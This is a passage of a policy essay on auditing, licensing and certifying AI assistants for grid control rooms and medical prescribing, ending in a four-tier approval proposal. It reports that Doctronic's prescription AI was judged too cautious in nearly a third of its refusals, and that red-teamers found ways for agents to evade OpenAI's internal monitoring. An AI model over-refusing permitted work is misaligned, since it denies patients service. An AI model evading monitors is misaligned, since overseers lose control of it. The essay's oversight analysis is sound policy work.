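Changing who pays the assessor may help even more. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Emissions are easier to measure than a language model's performance, but assessors of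 AI assistants would have the same reason to please the customers who pay them.

### Europe relies mostly on the provider's own assessment

The EU AI Act requires even less outside checking of software for the grid. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider, normally the vendor, intends it to be a *safety component* in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, this is because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. But the provider assesses its own compliance, and no notified body has to check the system before it goes on sale.

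Whether the control-room assistant counts as a safety component is not entirely clear. The amended definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says the European Commission's draft guidelines open only "a narrow gateway" to the high-risk class for infrastructure. But the Commission's examples of systems in that class include one that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. An assistant that recommends redispatch after a line trips looks very similar.

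However, the European Commission excludes a system that forecasts energy demand when separate equipment handles the core safety functions. A vendor might argue that its assistant is like the forecaster because a run-time check backs it up. The check does make the assistant safer, but it would be perverse if adding one exempted the vendor from showing that the assistant works.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the assistant, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Steptoe's *EU AI Act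 Amendments Enter into Force* explains that even for those products, a provider does not have to use an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and vendors have some reason to do it properly because they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the vendor writes, runs and marks its own tests, so a dishonest vendor would not have to deceive an outside assessor, which the breast-implant maker PIP had to do.

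### Licensing the assistant like a practitioner

Some researchers would treat medical AI as a new kind of clinician. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue that device rules suit single-purpose tools from one manufacturer. A generative product, by contrast, may combine one company's model with another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins.

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* proposes a licensing scheme for medical AI. An AI system would take examinations, then work under supervision at accredited health centres in a kind of residency. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of these to allow locally. The developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could put the system on probation, order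 changes or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the licence remained restricted, and developers would become liable as the system gained independence. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the approach, especially for AI that acts without supervision, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*.

Accrediting AI tools would require a large legal change because licensing laws are written for human applicants. In medicine, one proposal would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, with the FDA doing the initial assessment and state medical boards handling discipline. On the grid, NERC would have to create a certificate for software alongside the one for dispatchers.

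Utah has tested one part of the idea, supervised practice, without giving the AI an examination or a licence. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests there. The legal basis is a 12-month contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in which the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, or against doctors whose names appear on renewals because they relied on the AI. The state also specifies that the contract is not an endorsement or approval. Doctronic must report every month, the state can end the arrangement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

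Doctronic's AI system in Utah may renew 191 common drugs but may not start a new treatment. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every request. The company would then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of those and asked for more information on the other six or so. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, about two remained that neither doctor considered appropriate to renew. The AI declined to renew the other 28, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of them.

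These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases using only the information the AI had gathered. They might therefore have missed a problem the AI never asked about, just as an operator could miss an outage that the assistant left out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who tried to trick it.

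Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the agreement in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* as "a controlled test" and noted that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The state has since formed a working group with the board and begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists physician-style licensing as one of four long-term options, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

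A more ambitious pilot began that autumn. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne creams, chosen from pre-approved treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. If the app made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 55% chance of no such mistake among the first 600 patients. Evidence from 600 patients may be enough for acne creams, but it would be far too little for emergency switching.

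The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, so Nolla's app may still need FDA review as a medical device. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene. A grid pilot would need clearer permission, because a blackout can cross state lines.

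Supervised practice is the most valuable part of this design because it shows what a system does with real data, whereas an examination tests it on prepared questions. The supervisor can also widen the system's permissions in steps. Supervision works best when there are many cases. A control room with ten emergencies a year would need ten years to supervise 100 of them, but 100 such control rooms could together do so in about five weeks.

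A licence like a dispatcher's suits software badly. Losing a licence ends one dispatcher's career, and that threat makes people careful. It can't deter software, so any deterrent has to work on the company that sells it. Because every copy of an assistant has the same faults, a board that suspended one licence could remove the tool from 100 control rooms at once. It is also unclear whether a new model version should count as the same tool that passed.

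### The developer behind the vendor

All four designs depend on a company that no grid regulator can reach, the developer of the general-purpose model.

For most purposes the assessor doesn't need the model's internal numbers or its full training data, because testing the finished assistant reveals more about its advice. But the developer would have to provide:

- the exact version and settings, with notice before either changes;
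- known failures, including how often the model guesses when information is missing and how easily hidden instructions mislead it;
- enough about the training data to show whether test scenarios had leaked into it;
- access for testing under the same conditions that customers have, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

In Europe the law gives a regulator some leverage. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems and general-purpose models wherever they are based. Model developers must also give documentation to companies that build on their models. But Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the provider of a multi-purpose system takes on high-risk duties unless its documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. The easy response is for providers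 to forbid those uses in their terms, and a grid vendor might then find that its supplier's contract prohibits the product it sells.

Model developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

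With such access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. It has since started monitoring those of its most capable models.

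The comparison with bank examiners is limited because examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, while METR is there by invitation. These assessors also look mainly for dangers in the model itself, such as deception or loss of control. Their reports might help a grid assessor decide whether to trust a developer's records, but not whether an assistant reads an outage schedule correctly.

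The US government has asked for outside auditors too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose whom to hire, as PIP did.

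If these arrangements became more dependable, one assessment of a model could serve several sectors. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI-driven robots, calls for safeguards at the level of the model, the application and the organisation. That division would also suit licensed work. Hospitals, airlines and grid companies all need to know whether a model has changed and whether hidden instructions can mislead it. If 40 vendors across those sectors each paid $500,000 to have the same model examined, they would spend $20 million in total and get largely the same findings.

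Federal agencies share assessments of cloud computing services through a programme called FedRAMP. An accredited private assessor examines a service and the agencies reuse the findings, but each agency still decides whether the service suits its own purposes. Sector regulators could share a file on a general-purpose model in the same way. Each sector would still have to run its own tests of the finished assistant, because a hospital's results would not show how the model handles a power-flow problem.

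### Can anyone audit a language model well enough?

Tom Alrich, who writes about the grid's cyber security standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that a language model should never control the grid. He says people accept a risky technology only if they can assess its risks beforehand and its supplier can fix serious faults. Engineers can read the rules in an older expert system, but a language model is too complex for anyone to follow, so nobody can be sure that it will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Nor can a supplier be sure that a fault it has suppressed won't return in a slightly different form. Alrich also argues that the rules on staff access should never treat such a model like a person who has passed a background check.

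People and conventional software have never given the grid complete certainty, so Alrich's claim that "the grid needs 100% certainty" would rule them out too. The alarm program that stalled in 2003 had run for millions of hours before its fault appeared. Engineers manage such risks by limiting the damage a single failure can cause.

The point about repairs is harder to answer. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often show that the fault is gone, but a vendor that adjusts a language model can only retest it and report a new upper bound on its error rate. This is a strong reason not to let the model send commands unless conventional software can block them.

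Alrich has no objection to a model that advises an authorised person, and suggests that only very naive staff would follow it blindly. The doctors in Pakistan were not naive and had been trained to use AI, yet errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. Alrich's argument is therefore more persuasive about control than about advice, where it assumes more human review than researchers have found.

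### Who an approval would shut out

The opposite complaint is that any approval would protect large vendors and keep useful tools away from people who need them. Suppose a certificate costs $1 million. A vendor with 50 customers can recover that by charging each $20,000, but a newcomer with two would have to charge each $500,000. Large firms can also afford to help write the rules, as Amazon and Boeing did for EASA's proposal.

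Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the people a tool injures. Doctronic told Utah that all but five of the state's counties had too few primary care doctors in at least part of their territory. A patient there who runs out of blood pressure tablets is worse off without a good renewal service, and a dispatcher tracking thousands of outages by hand will sometimes miss one.

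These costs are a good reason to confine outside assessment to uses where an error could do serious harm before anyone could catch it. They are a weaker argument against having any scheme, because without a common certificate a new vendor has to satisfy each utility's own questionnaire, and a cautious buyer will probably choose a vendor it already knows. A certificate that every utility accepts could help a small firm with a good product, provided the fee depended on the firm's sales and the assessor had to meet a deadline.

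### A proposal in four tiers

The following scheme is a proposal for the US grid that combines the more useful parts of the four designs, and no regulator has adopted it. The tier depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone would have time to check it independently.

| Tier | What the assistant does | Who decides | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds and quotes procedures outside emergencies | The company | An entry in a shared register, with the version in use |
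| 2 | Recommends actions that staff then check independently, such as next week's outages | The company, with inspection at its regular audits | An evidence file, and records showing that staff really make the check |
| 3 | Recommends actions when an operator has only minutes | An accredited assessor certifies the version, and NERC's regional body authorises the company's use | Agreed error limits, a separate run-time check and a test in the company's own control room |
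| 4 | Prepares commands for one-keystroke approval, or sends them | The regulator approves each use | Everything in tier 3, conventional software that can block any command, and a period of supervised practice |

The assistant in the invented case belongs in tier 3. The assessor would certify the vendor's version once for all its customers, after testing it on emergencies the vendor had not seen. The regional body would then check only what differs between control rooms, such as the data connections and the operators' training. Neither reviewer would assume that operators catch errors unless the company had measured how many they catch.

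NERC could create these duties through a standard that binds only the companies. It would not need power over vendors or model developers, since a company could not use a product in tier 3 without a certificate. If a developer refused to identify its model version or give notice of changes, the vendor's product could not be certified. The vendor could then switch to another developer or run a downloadable model on the company's own computers. The vendor might have few options at first, because the grid is a small market for the largest developers.

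Vendors should not choose or pay their assessors directly. NERC already collects its budget through charges on electricity suppliers, and it could use a similar fund to pay assessors and assign them. If assessments cost $20 million a year, spreading that over the roughly four billion megawatt-hours the US consumes would add half a cent per megawatt-hour, or about five cents a year for a typical household. Vendors would also pay the fund a fee in proportion to their sales.

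A standard like this would take years to write. In the meantime, a few companies could run a time-limited pilot, as Utah has, with public results and an independent reviewer from the start. They should begin with tier 2 tasks, which arise often enough to provide evidence quickly. Promotion to a higher tier should require a new decision, because the pressure to widen a successful pilot starts early. Doctronic's founders were already discussing a longer list of drugs, and tuning the system to approve more renewals, while doctors were still reviewing every request.

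The regulator also needs a milder option than complete withdrawal. If a certified assistant turned out to mishandle outage records, withdrawing it everywhere could leave 100 control rooms without a tool they depend on, perhaps during a heatwave. The regulator could instead move that version down to tier 1 within hours. Operators could still use it to look up procedures, but they would have to plan their own switching until the vendor had corrected and retested the tool.
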